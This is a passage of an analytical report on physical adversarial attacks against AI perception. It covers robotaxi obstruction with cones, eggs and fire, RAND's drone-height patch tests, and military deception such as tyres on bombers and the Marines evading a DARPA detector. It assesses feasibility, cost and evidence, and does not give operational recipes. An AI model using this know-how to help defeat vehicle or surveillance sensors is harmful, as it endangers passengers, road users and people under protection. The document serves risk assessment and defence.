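Finally, they printed patches on ordinary A4 paper, attached them to a real stop sign in a laboratory and photographed it. The attack worked fairly well under different lighting, but a slight change in camera angle could make it fail. In the limited time they had, and despite their expertise in both AI and cybersecurity, they could not find a reliable way to produce robust patches. They concluded that attacks on real roads would take significant resources and knowledge, and that this should lower the threat rating, especially as changing a sign at random might have a similar effect.

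Hamon and Junklewitz's attempt is better evidence of the skill required than a rating based on reading papers, because it shows what happened when capable newcomers tried to use public code. But it covers one method and one team, and they stopped when they ran out of time. A determined attacker could continue. They found no standard software for making physical patches in 2023, and better software could remove much of the work. On the other hand, they used a research model that they could inspect, which would have made the task easier than attacking a commercial car.

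### What ratings can say about the attacker

Ratings can show which attacks someone with a given amount of money, skill and access could carry out. Predicting who will attack also requires knowing what the attacker wants. Hamon and Junklewitz note that there is no empirical basis for claims about why people might attack traffic signs or what they would gain.

Impact ratings measure harm to the victim rather than value to the attacker, so they don't fill this gap. Stopping a robotaxi with a traffic cone takes no skill and no special knowledge or equipment, so its feasibility is high. If the car stops safely and nobody is hurt, the safety impact is negligible and the formula Kühr and colleagues use gives a risk of 1. But the car can no longer drive, so the operational impact is severe and the risk is 5. The standard doesn't specify how to weigh these categories, and neither score reflects how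 much a prankster may enjoy stopping the car.

The Irvine score has a similar problem with stealth. Cones aren't among its eight kinds of attack, but a cone would presumably get 1 for deployability, 1/3 for stealth and 1 for cost. Its score of 0.33 would rank it below covering an entire car with a computed pattern, which is hard to believe for people who attack cars for fun.

The cone scores low because the rating treats visibility as a disadvantage for every attacker, but activists usually want people to see what they have done. Leaving out stealth for activists raises the cone's score to 1, the same as the printed image and the patch, while camouflage gets 0.67. For a thief, the score would need to include stealth, and reliability would also matter a great deal. Chakraborty and Chen plan to replace their own values with results from a user study, which would help only if the study distinguished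 between types of attacker, because an average over all of them might not describe anyone likely to attack a car.

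## Attacks on robotaxis in city streets

People have been attacking robotaxis for years, and their choices are some evidence of what attackers want, since no user study of attackers exists. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, brought its self-driving cars to Chandler, Arizona, in 2017. Within a couple of years, police there were dealing with residents who threw rocks or pointed weapons at the cars. Most attacks since then have needed as little preparation.

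### Eggs in Arizona

Ahwatukee Foothills News' *Waymo endures accidents and harassment in Chandler* counts at least 20 police call-outs over 18 months up to 2021, but some were for ordinary crashes. Among the hostile incidents, someone threw an ice cream cone at a moving car, and a few days later someone threw eggs at several cars. A pedestrian punched a car and knocked its mirror out of place. Two motorcyclists blocked another car from leaving a car park until it drove around them. The only arrest the article mentions for a deliberate threat was in 2018, after a man aimed a gun at a Waymo.

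The ordinary crashes also give a rough idea of what happens when a self-driving car brakes for no obvious reason, which is what a phantom object is meant to make it do. In three cases, a human driver ran into a Waymo that had slowed or stopped unexpectedly. After one of these crashes, a Waymo employee told police that the car "came to a sudden stop without warning". Both vehicles had minor damage and nobody was hurt. Three crashes on city streets are a small sample, and the same braking on a motorway could cause much more harm.

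### Cones in San Francisco

In 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel began immobilising Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Cuthbertson explains in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs* that the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard that the car can't pass.

A manufacturer could try to train its software to recognise a cone on the bonnet as a trick, because cones are not normally found there. Cones placed on the road around a car are a harder problem, because the software correctly identifies them as real cones and the planner responds as its designers intended. A car trained to push through cones would endanger road workers.

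Robotaxis' weakness to traffic cones was public knowledge before the protests. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* (2021) records a BBC story about a driverless Waymo in Arizona that blocked a road after cones confused it, although nobody had attacked it. The car then drove away from the crew sent to help it.

Safe Street Rebel wanted to publicise its complaint that the cars were already a nuisance. According to KQED, the group had catalogued hundreds of near misses and blunders that involved no cones, including cars running red lights, hitting the back of a bus and blocking bike paths. "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are," an organiser said. Waymo and Cruise replied that their cars were far safer than human drivers and had covered millions of driverless miles without killing anyone or causing a life-threatening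 injury.

Fortune (2023) reports that the city's fire department had logged 66 incidents involving robotaxis since May 2022, or about one every six days. Cars had driven over fire hoses, blocked fire engines and entered active fire scenes. Because robotaxis were already disrupting the city without interference, it is difficult to say how much extra disruption the activists caused by stopping them with cones.

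The coning campaign had limited success. In August 2023, California's regulator allowed both companies to expand their paid services. Cruise lost its permit that October, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck. The accident and the company's handling of it harmed Cruise far more than the cones did.

### When there is a passenger inside

A forced stop is usually the mildest outcome of an attack, unless a passenger has reason to fear the people outside. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) describes a woman riding alone whose robotaxi stopped because men were standing in front of it, demanding her phone number. A group of passengers in another car said a gang had "jumped" them and spray-painted the windows at about 7:30 on a Saturday evening. A taxi driver might have reversed or found a way around,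 but a robotaxi often stays where it is until the attackers leave.

These attackers needed only their own bodies. They relied on the car being designed not to hit pedestrians, which is one of its most important safety features. More accurate perception would not help, because the car had correctly detected a person in its path. Any remedy would have to come from the car's planning software, remote staff or the police.

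Other attacks in 2024 cost Waymo more. The company sued a San Francisco resident, alleging that she slashed the tyres of 19 cars in three days, some with passengers inside, and caused nearly $22,000 in damage. That is about $1,150 per car for an attack that needs only a sharp object. Waymo also sued an Oakland man, alleging that he deliberately hit one of its cars twice with his Tesla and caused $46,000 in damage. This method is not cheap, because it puts the attacker's own car at risk. Waymo sought compensation and punitive damages in both cases.

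### Fires

A crowd in San Francisco surrounded an empty Waymo in February 2024 and threw a firework inside, according to Cuthbertson. In June 2025, protesters in downtown Los Angeles spray-painted several Waymo cars and set them on fire. L.A. TACO's *What Happens When a Waymo Gets Pulled Over in Los Angeles?* (2025) says that a burning Waymo quickly became a symbol of the protests.

The protests were about immigration raids, and much of the graffiti was against ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The robotaxis were convenient targets because they were in the street, belonged to a large company and had no driver who might resist or get hurt. Arson has always been cheap, and the Los Angeles fires followed a political event unrelated to the price of arson or any change in the technology.

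Setting fire to a car, slashing its tyres and breaking its windows also aren't physical adversarial attacks, since they don't depend on what the car perceives. Cones and people standing in the road do work through the car's perception.

### Four incidents and a set of charges

In August 2025, San Francisco prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man over a series of attacks on Waymo cars. According to the allegations reported in Silicon Valley Daily's *Man Charged With Vandalizing Waymo Vehicles* (2025), he dived onto a car's bonnet on 4 July and put a cone over its sensors. On 29 July, he allegedly damaged the tyres and mirror of one car and, less than half an hour later, the top sensor and a windscreen wiper of another. On 11 August, he allegedly stamped on a car's windscreen until it caved in, while a passenger was inside.

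He faces three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 of damage and one count of vandalism causing less. The complaint also alleges that he committed these offences while on release in other felony cases, one of which involved damage to a Waymo.

All four incidents took place in daylight, three of them before ten in the morning, against cars covered in cameras. Nassi's team thought the loss of anonymity had kept attackers away, but it evidently doesn't deter everyone. The list of incidents can't show how many people the cameras deterred, because it includes only attacks that happened.

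### Thirty eggings in Denver

The longest series of cone attacks began in Denver in September 2026, the month Waymo started its service there. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that a man stops his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, surrounds it with cones so that it can't leave, throws eggs at it and drives away. Sometimes he throws the eggs from inside his car. Waymo attributes at least 30 such incidents to him.

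Jeff Hunley, a passenger, filmed an attack from inside a robotaxi. He said he was "more shocked than scared" and didn't think the attacker had noticed him. This is only one passenger's impression, but it would fit an attacker who had a grievance against the cars or the company and didn't want to frighten anyone.

The Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing competitor of Waymo. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* offers this as an explanation for his anger, since robotaxis could reduce his income. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, more cautiously calls the motives "hazy". Nobody has publicly identified the man, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether he drives for Lyft. If he does, he resembles the aggrieved driver Garfinkel imagined in 2017, who used a laser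 pointer.

#### What the eggs cost Waymo

Reports of Waymo's losses differ. Attack of the Fanboy puts the cost at about $2,000 so far, as does Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which quotes an earlier news report at length. Cuthbertson gives $800 to $2,000 per vehicle. HeadTopics' *Denver Vigilante Targets Waymo Robotaxis With Eggs And Cones*, a summary of a Daily Mail story, gives about $800 per incident and up to $2,000 with lost time and labour included.

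These versions can't all be right. A total of $2,000 for 30 incidents would be about $67 each, which seems low for professional cleaning and a period out of service. Thirty incidents would cost $24,000 at $800 each and $60,000 at $2,000 each. The $2,000 may cover only the seven incidents that Waymo took to the police, at about $286 each. The $2,000 total appears in more reports, but several of them rely on the same few local articles, so their agreement is weak evidence.

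Even the highest figure is minor for a company that has spent billions of dollars on its cars. The loss of service was also small. Waymo has more than 100 cars in Denver. If every egging took a car off the road for a full day, the company lost 30 car-days out of roughly 7,000 over ten weeks, or 0.4 per cent. There is also no sign that the man has turned the city against the service, and the mayor has praised Waymo.

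#### What happened to the man

Waymo's cars had recorded the man, and police had photographs, video and details of the Corolla, but they made no arrest. When police took the case to the Denver District Attorney's Office, a deputy district attorney decided it was a civil matter. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," a spokesman for the office said.

The office then softened its position. Tangermann quotes the same spokesman saying that prosecutors were collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney to find a legal way "to make this behavior stop". A former US attorney for Colorado, cited by HeadTopics, argued that the cleaning costs probably do amount to criminal mischief. If so, the disagreement over $67 or $800 matters legally. In early December, Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*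 reported that officials were still considering whether the man had committed a crime they could prosecute.

The cameras should have raised the man's chance of being caught, but if cleaning doesn't count as damage, he faces almost no penalty and the cameras make little difference. He may not have known this when he started, but anyone who has followed the news since November does, though prosecutors haven't yet made a decision.

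Thirty attacks without an arrest do not prove that capture is very unlikely. If each attack carried an independent 5 per cent chance of capture, the figure in the earlier invented example, an attacker would get through 30 of them about 21 per cent of the time. Waymo also reported only seven of the incidents, which limited what the police could do about the rest. An operator that wants to raise the risk for attackers could start by reporting every attack, though this would bring paperwork and publicity.

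### Cost to the attacker and cost to the operator

| Attack | What the attacker used | Operator's loss | What happened to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramming, San Francisco Bay Area, March 2024 | his own car | $46,000 | Waymo sued |
| Slashed tyres on 19 cars, San Francisco, June 2024 | something sharp | about $1,150 per car | Waymo sued |
| Four incidents, San Francisco, July and August 2025 | a cone, hands and feet | over $400 on three counts, less on the fourth | criminal charges |
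| 30 eggings, Denver, September to November 2026 | cones, eggs and a car to carry them | $67 to $2,000 per incident, depending on the report | no charges by early December |

The table's figures for losses and its accounts of the attackers' actions are allegations or company estimates. None of the attacks required technical skill. Apart from the ramming, the attackers used things that cost a few dollars or nothing, while Waymo lost tens, hundreds or thousands of dollars each time. This difference matters less than it might appear to, because none of the attackers collected the money Waymo lost. They spent time and took risks for whatever satisfaction the attack gave them.

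The cone did the least damage of these methods. In Denver, it held the car still while the man threw eggs, and the reported losses come from cleaning the car and taking it out of service. In San Francisco, a cone over the sensors was followed within weeks by broken mirrors and a caved-in windscreen. Someone who is angry at a robotaxi and standing next to it can damage it without tricking its perception.

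Every adult in Denver could also get cones and eggs from the day the service opened, yet the reports attribute all 30 attacks to one man. If the allegations are correct, he and the two San Francisco suspects accused of repeated attacks account for at least 53. The press probably exaggerates this concentration, because a long series of attacks attracts more attention than a single prank. Still, the price was equally low for everyone, and very few people responded to it. Something else must have set these three apart, such as a grievance, a taste for confrontation or, in some cases, a mental state in which they hardly considered the cost.

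If a few people commit a large share of the attacks, stopping one of them could prevent dozens. The number of attacks would also be a poor guide to how many people are willing to attack, since a city could go from no attacks to thirty because one person moved there.

### How common attacks are

Waymo told The San Francisco Standard in 2024 that such events were "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of monthly trips. That is plausible from a passenger's point of view, since even 100 attacks a month would affect only one trip in 2,000 if there were 200,000 trips. But "exceedingly rare" doesn't specify a rate, and the company has an interest in describing the attacks that way.

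Waymo's service has grown a great deal since then. According to Stumpf, its cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million each week. Small (2026) put the fleet at nearly 4,000 cars in August 2026. At that size, each car averages about 1,000 miles a week.

At that pace, 100 cars in Denver would cover about a million miles in ten weeks, so the man attacked a car roughly once every 33,000 miles driven. The same rate across the whole fleet would mean about 120 attacks a week. The Denver attacks made the news because they were unusual, so it would be wrong to assume the same rate elsewhere.

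The Denver case shows how incomplete public records can be. Waymo counted 30 incidents and reported seven to police, so a researcher relying on police reports would have missed more than three quarters of them. National newspapers did not cover the story until late November, more than two months after the service opened. Operators have the best data, since their cars film nearly everything around them. A reliable rate would require them to publish records of every deliberate obstruction and the miles driven in each city, and to count cones and blocked roads separately from ordinary vandalism.

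### Many cars stopping at once

The events that stopped many robotaxis at once in San Francisco were not attacks. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stalled at junctions. Waymo said that its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. During the power cut, the cars sent so many requests at once that some had to wait for an answer, which added to the congestion.

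This is a common-cause failure in two stages. The power cut affected many cars in the same way, and the cars then depended on the same group of people for help. The trouble arose because many cars waited cautiously at dark junctions at the same time, whereas a single car doing so would have been a minor nuisance.

A second example came on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars blocked junctions and held up traffic as more than 100,000 people tried to go home from a fireworks show on the San Francisco waterfront. Small reports that some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours. At least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire.

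Waymo's fleet was spread over several cities, so probably far fewer of its cars were on the waterfront than the roughly 2,500 in the Manhattan simulation by Vivek and colleagues. But the streets were already full, and drivers had little room to get around a stopped car. A threshold calculated for ordinary traffic could therefore be much too high for a crowded night.

Robotaxis have also blocked traffic on a smaller scale without a crowd or a power cut. KQED describes dozens of them mistakenly gathering in a residential cul-de-sac in 2023 and clogging the street. In 2026, a single Waymo held up traffic in Austin, Texas, apparently because it couldn't handle a puddle.

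Someone who wanted to recreate the blackout would have to put out traffic lights across a city by attacking the power grid or the signals, which would also affect hospitals and every other driver. The Denver man's 30 attacks, spread over weeks, never produced anything comparable. Operators can reduce the risk without planning for attackers, for example by having more staff available in an emergency or by letting cars handle more situations on their own.

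### Computed patches on public roads

None of the attacks in this record used a patch or other computed pattern. The attackers used cones, eggs, fire, paint and their feet, as expected if attackers prefer easier methods. But patch attacks are also the kind most likely to be missing from such a record if they did occur.

People notice a cone on a robotaxi's bonnet and film it. If a patterned sticker made a robotaxi ignore a stop sign, a witness might blame the software. To identify the attack, somebody would have to examine the sign, recognise the pattern as deliberate and test it against the car's model. A failed attempt would leave only an odd sticker. The AI Incident Database entry on the Arizona cones consists of press reports, and a database built this way can include such an attack only after someone has recognised it and a journalist has written about it.

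The value of a search that finds no attacks therefore depends on how many it would have caught. Suppose attackers had tried patches on robotaxis 20 times, each attempt had a 6.67 per cent chance of working (the average for hiding signs from commercial cars), and one success in ten was recognised and reported. The chance of finding no reports would still be 87 per cent. With 1,000 attempts, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

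The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and robotaxis may be harder to fool than the private cars in those tests. Under such assumptions, a search that found no cases would be good evidence against widespread use of patches but almost no evidence against a few isolated attempts. Operators could search more thoroughly than a public database allows, because they can check the recordings from every drive past a sign that one of their cars misread.

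## Insurgents and armies against military sensors

None of the recorded attacks on robotaxis used a computed pattern, but such patterns are more likely to appear in war. An army can pay specialists for months of work, and its soldiers' lives may depend on fooling the machine. But armies have long experience of hiding and faking things without computation, so a new method has to work better than camouflage to be worth the effort.

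### RAND's tests for the Pentagon

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) examines whether computed attacks could hide a valuable vehicle from American surveillance. The researchers did the work at RAND, a US research organisation, for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. They finished in August 2021, so the results describe the recognition models of that time.

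In this scenario, US forces search with cameras, radar and equipment that intercepts communications. Analysts can look at only a small part of the data, so software searches it and they check what it finds. The enemy has to change what the sensors receive, because an enemy who could break into the computers would do something more destructive there.

The team first measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. It trained a simple neural network to sort pictures 32 pixels across into ten kinds of object, such as trucks and ships. The network was right 73 per cent of the time. The team then attacked it by altering every pixel of each picture, using different amounts of knowledge about the network.

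| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| Architecture and training data | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, so even the attacker with no knowledge lowered the network's accuracy most of the way to that level.

This result fits poorly with one of the study's main findings, that such attacks require a great deal of knowledge. Full knowledge lowered the accuracy by only ten more percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's substitute model closely resembled the real one because their pictures were so uniform. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to make the two models less alike, accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 per cent. A real enemy couldn't alter every pixel of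 the images from somebody else's camera, and it would have to collect and label its own aerial images, which could make the gap larger.

The team tried two defences, and both had drawbacks. One was to keep spare models in case an enemy stole the first. Splitting the training data between three models weakened each one, and their accuracy under the black-box attack was 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. The other defence scrambled the pixels before the network received them. This made attacks much less effective but reduced ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent. Under the rule from Raff and colleagues, that loss is worthwhile only if at least a fifth of the pictures are under attack, which is hard to imagine in peacetime but possible in a war.

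### A Jeep in the desert

The team then tried the attack outdoors, driving a Jeep around a remote property while a professional photographer filmed from a drone at up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team had put printed patches, designed with full knowledge of three detection models, on the Jeep and on the ground along its route.

When the team digitally added patches to pictures, detection fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patches worked only when the camera was no more than about 100 feet (30 metres) up. Near that height, they made two of the models detect the Jeep as two objects. Higher up, the camera couldn't capture the pattern clearly enough for it to work.

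The conditions were hard for the detectors too. None of the three had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the vehicle a building even when no patch was present. A model trained on the vehicles and landscape used in the test might have been harder to mislead, even at low altitude.

Surveillance aircraft fly much higher than the drone did. To look the same size to the same camera, a patch one metre wide at 100 feet would have to be 250 metres wide at 25,000 feet. Military cameras have stronger lenses, which reduces the figure, but Zhang and colleagues still expect patches at least as large as football fields, too large for a vehicle to carry. An enemy might paint one beside a fixed site, but would have to repaint it whenever the other side noticed it and retrained its model.

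They also calculate that a patch working in 99 per cent of frames would fail to hide a moving vehicle, because at 30 frames a second the model would still detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to follow it. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which they rarely are, so the gaps between detections could be much longer. The limit on altitude is stronger evidence against patches because it came from a flight and doesn't depend on this assumption.

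### Radar and voices

Corner reflectors are cheap metal objects that send radar pulses back towards the sensor and show up as bright spots. In the study's simulated radar images, putting reflectors on vehicles reduced a detector's combined score for finding vehicles and identifying their types from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56.

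Zhang and colleagues expect that large enough reflectors could cover a scene completely, though they didn't test real ones. But a bright spot shows that something man-made is probably there, which may lead the other side to send a camera. An enemy with a transmitter that feeds the radar false signals could mislead the analysts as well as the software, so it would have no reason to use a signal that fools only the software.

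The test on intercepted speech compared a computed attack with crude ones. It used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and a program that identified the speaker correctly 82 per cent of the time.

| Change to the recording | Speaker identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Ordinary static did more than twice as much damage as the computed noise. The comparison is slightly unfair because the computed noise was designed to fool a program that transcribes speech, not one that identifies speakers. But the computed noise also stopped working when the team sent the recording by radio.

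When the team plotted measurements of the recordings, the crudely altered ones formed clear groups, while the computed ones were much harder to distinguish from the originals. Zhang and colleagues were less dismissive of audio attacks than of image attacks. They cite a newer audio attack that needed no inside knowledge and worked 70 to 100 per cent of the time when played through the air, though only in quiet laboratories.

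### What the study concluded and what it left out

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide things from military software are difficult to design and deploy, and that ordinary concealment is often cheaper, more practical and more effective. The speech test supports this comparison. For cameras, the team didn't test a patch against a camouflage net or give prices for either. Their claim about cost is therefore a judgement, but a reasonable one, because the patch needs specialists and stops working at 30 metres.

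The study also recommends combining several sensors, since a printed patch doesn't affect radar, but it didn't test a combined system, and its main example of one failed. Before Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, its software reclassified her at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the record of her movement each time. Two of the three kinds of sensor failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend that software keep a continuous record of each object even when its label changes.

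Smith and Ingram (2025), of the US government laboratory Sandia, cite the RAND study in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape when Developing and Deploying AI Systems* when they write that academic attacks may fail in real situations. They consider hacking often more practical for an attacker who can get access to the computers. Their agreement shows that RAND's conclusion was still credible four years after its tests ended, but it adds no new test results.

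The study's main gap is that it covered only the hiding of real vehicles and left out decoys, because time and resources were limited and the sponsor preferred that focus. Decoys could be the more serious problem. Suppose the software finds 100 real vehicles a day and the analysts can check 200 detections. If the enemy adds 900 decoys that the software accepts as vehicles, the analysts can check only a fifth of the detections and will miss about 80 of the real vehicles, even though the enemy hid none of them.

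Decoys also have a weakness that successful hiding attacks lack, which is that they leave analysts something to examine. Analysts will examine some decoys and can use each one they recognise to retrain the software. How long decoys keep working therefore depends on how quickly the other side can retrain its model and send it to the units that use it.

### Simpler methods in use

The best-known cases outside RAND's tests involve simpler methods, and there is no public evidence that any of the attackers computed a pattern to fool a model.

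| Case | Attacker | Method | Effect on the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone video, Iraq, found in 2008 | armed groups | interception | none; insurgents watched the same pictures |
| Test of a US detection system, reported in 2023 | a state's own troops | ordinary concealment | the system missed eight people out of eight |
| Tyres and painted aircraft, Russia, from 2023 | a state | ordinary deception | unmeasured |
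| Gaza border, October 2023 | an armed group | explosives dropped from drones | sensors destroyed or without power |

The Marines' test best illustrates RAND's point about ordinary concealment. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells it from a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, a writer on military technology. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built a system to detect approaching people. A squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of it to train it. On the seventh day, they tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

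The Marines didn't have to compute anything, but they knew that the system had learned from people walking because it had been trained on them. An insurgent would have to guess this or discover it under fire. The system was also working without a sentry, who would presumably have noticed a cardboard box approaching and heard the Marines giggling inside it. Eight successes are too few to estimate a precise success rate, and Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test didn't represent what such systems could do by 2023.

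Still, the Marines found several methods that worked within a day, while RAND's specialists designed patches with full knowledge of the target, and the patches stopped working at 30 metres. The tests differed too much to compare success rates, but the Marines' methods clearly took less effort.

### Tyres and painted bombers

States used cheap deception in war long before recognition software existed. Comiter compares attacks on AI to the inflatable tanks that the Allies placed across from Calais in 1944 to mislead German reconnaissance. The balloons had to look like tanks to a person, but a few stray marks may be enough to fool software. His comparison shows why armies are interested in decoys, though RAND's flights suggest that stray marks do little when the camera is far away.

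In the autumn of 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers at Engels, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said in 2024 that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Some observers had thought the tyres were protection against explosions. Moore's remark is good evidence of the tyres' purpose, but she gave no figures, so it is weak evidence of their effect.

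Russia also painted outlines of aircraft on the ground. RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* quotes Justin Bronk, an airpower expert at the British think tank, who thought the aim was probably to attract attack drones that recognise an aircraft's shape with simple cameras. The War Zone's earlier article *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* describes new paint on Black Sea Fleet warships that was probably meant to break up their outlines for a missile's image-matching software.

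Outsiders can't tell whether the designers of that paint tested it against a copy of the software. A state that had a good computed pattern would want to keep it secret so that the other side couldn't retrain against it. The public record is therefore better evidence of what armed groups can do than of what states can do.

Moore was more concerned about the speed of the response than about the tyres. If an army takes six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else there the next day. RAND had assumed a software fix would take days to weeks to develop. On Moore's figure, a method that costs almost nothing to design could be useful for months.

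Decoys may have to become more expensive as the software improves. The War Zone reported that General David Allvin, the US Air Force's chief of staff, said an inflatable F-35 wouldn't convince anyone and that a good decoy has to imitate a real aircraft's signature and routine. Ukraine has used physical decoys more than Russia has, according to the same article.

### The attack on the bomber bases

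On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched small drones from trucks deep inside Russia at bombers on several air bases. Africk, in *Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers avoided decoy aircraft*, compared satellite pictures of the bases and concluded that neither the tyres nor the flat decoys had misled the drones. Estimates of the damage vary with what people count. CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* says the drones struck more than 40 aircraft. Africk reports that analysts at Janes, a defence intelligence company, identified 22 damaged or destroyed. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* estimates that 11 strategic bombers were lost.

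Vialko reports the same judgement from Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, in *Painted planes and tires couldn't save Russia's bombers*. Ukraine had an interest in presenting the Russian measures as useless. It also released the drone footage, and would have had little reason to publish film of a drone hitting a painting of a plane. The deception didn't protect the bases, since bombers were destroyed, but it may have wasted an unknown number of drones.

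The attack is also a poor test of deception against AI, because people were flying the drones. CEPA, a US think tank, writes that Ukrainian operators steered the drones towards weak points such as fuel tanks, and that machine vision may have helped in the last moments, though there is "no direct evidence" of this. The Council on Foreign Relations cites reports that Ukraine used old Russian aircraft in museums to train algorithms for at least part of the attack. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) repeats these reports but cautions that the full details were not yet known.

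Tyres on a bomber do not stop a person from recognising it. If software did guide some of the drones, their success would be evidence that tyres do not work well against software either, because tyres should confuse a model trained on clean museum aircraft. For now, the attack supports only the narrower conclusion that cheap deception gives little protection against a human operator with a live picture. The aircraft were parked in the open, and hangars might have protected them better.

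### Drones that recognise their targets

Software is taking over more of a drone's final approach because jamming can cut the drone's link to its operator. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* reports CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar's estimate that AI-guided drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine.

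This means a decoy that once attracted eight or nine drones would now attract one or two. To waste the same number, it would have to fool the software four to nine times as often as it fooled human operators. It might, since software can keep making the same mistake when no human checks it. Bondar's estimate doesn't include how often AI-guided drones attack decoys, which an army would need to know.

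Attack drones also weaken RAND's objection to patches, because they fly right up to the target. But with a camera and patch like RAND's, the pattern would start to work at 30 metres, less than two seconds before a drone travelling at 60 km/h reached the vehicle. If the drone had already locked on, an error that late might not make it miss. A decoy can work from much further away because it only has to look like a vehicle, not disrupt a particular model.

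### Twenty-six-dollar software in Iraq

Armed groups usually have less money and fewer specialists than states, but they can use equipment that others have developed. In December 2008, US forces captured a militant in Iraq whose laptop contained video from American drones, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Iraqi Militants Tap Into UAV Video Feeds Using $25.95 COTS Software*. The insurgents had used SkyGrabber, a commercial program for downloading satellite broadcasts.

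Iraqi insurgents intercepted video that Predator drones were sending unencrypted. *Predator drone download by Iraqi insurgents wasn't 'hacking'*, in The Christian Science Monitor, compares them to viewers watching a free broadcast. They needed a computer, a satellite dish and a program that people in Baghdad used for watching football. Accounts of cheap attacks on expensive machines often include this case, but the drones, worth about $4 million each, flew normally and their cameras worked, so it wasn't an attack on perception. The insurgents gained a chance to find out where the Americans were looking.

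US officials had known about the weakness in drone video feeds since the 1990s but assumed that local enemies wouldn't know how to use it. AFP's *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) quotes an unnamed defence official saying that the problem had been "taken care of". Three years later, according to *UAV video remains free to download* (2012), the military had encrypted only 30 to 50 per cent of the feeds and was aiming to finish in 2014.

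RAND's repair time of days to weeks applies to software. Encrypting the video meant upgrading several parts of the drones' link to the ground, so a weakness that anyone could exploit for $26 remained in part of the fleet for years after its discovery. A cheap attack that exploits hardware may keep working much longer than an adversarial patch designed against one version of a model.

### The Gaza border

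Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 is the clearest case of cheap equipment disabling an automated defence with grave results. Israel had spent $1.1 billion on a barrier about 40 miles long, with radar, cameras, other sensors and remote-controlled weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that drones of the kind Hamas used were available online from $6,500.

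Hamas drones destroyed sensors and their power supplies. C4ISRNET's *Hamas drones helped catch Israel off guard, experts say* (2023) describes footage published by Hamas's military wing of a small drone dropping an explosive on a communications tower's generators. In another video, a similar weapon appears to blow up a machine-gun turret. These weren't physical adversarial attacks, because they didn't deceive the sensors, but the result was the same as successful blinding.

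The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas and Hezbollah's drone warfare poses new threats to Israel's security* (2024) reports that dozens of drones blinded the observation crews, which allowed squads to reach the fence and blow holes in it. The attack killed about 1,200 people, according to Israel's revised count.

Fifty drones at $6,500 each would cost $325,000, or about 0.03 per cent of the price of the barrier. That comparison is misleading because the drones were only one part of the attack. The Middle East Institute reports that snipers also shot at cameras, communications from the army's southern Gaza headquarters were jammed, and Hamas fired about 3,000 rockets within 20 minutes. Hundreds of fighters then had to cross the border. Besides cheap drones, the operation required an organisation that could train people in secret and was willing to lose many of them.

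Much of the damage came from common-cause failure. Even undamaged cameras, radios and remote-controlled guns are useless if they lose power or the connection to their operators. The Independent's *The 'kamikaze' weapons Israel's soldiers will fear most in Gaza* explains that disabling communications equipment kept duty officers from monitoring the area by video. A more accurate recognition model would not have helped, because the officers had no video to watch.

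The Christian Science Monitor reports that the Israeli army and the Shin Bet security service later blamed their intelligence failure on relying too much on technology and too little on people. More soldiers near the fence would have been a backup that didn't depend on the towers, though the same attack would have endangered them too.

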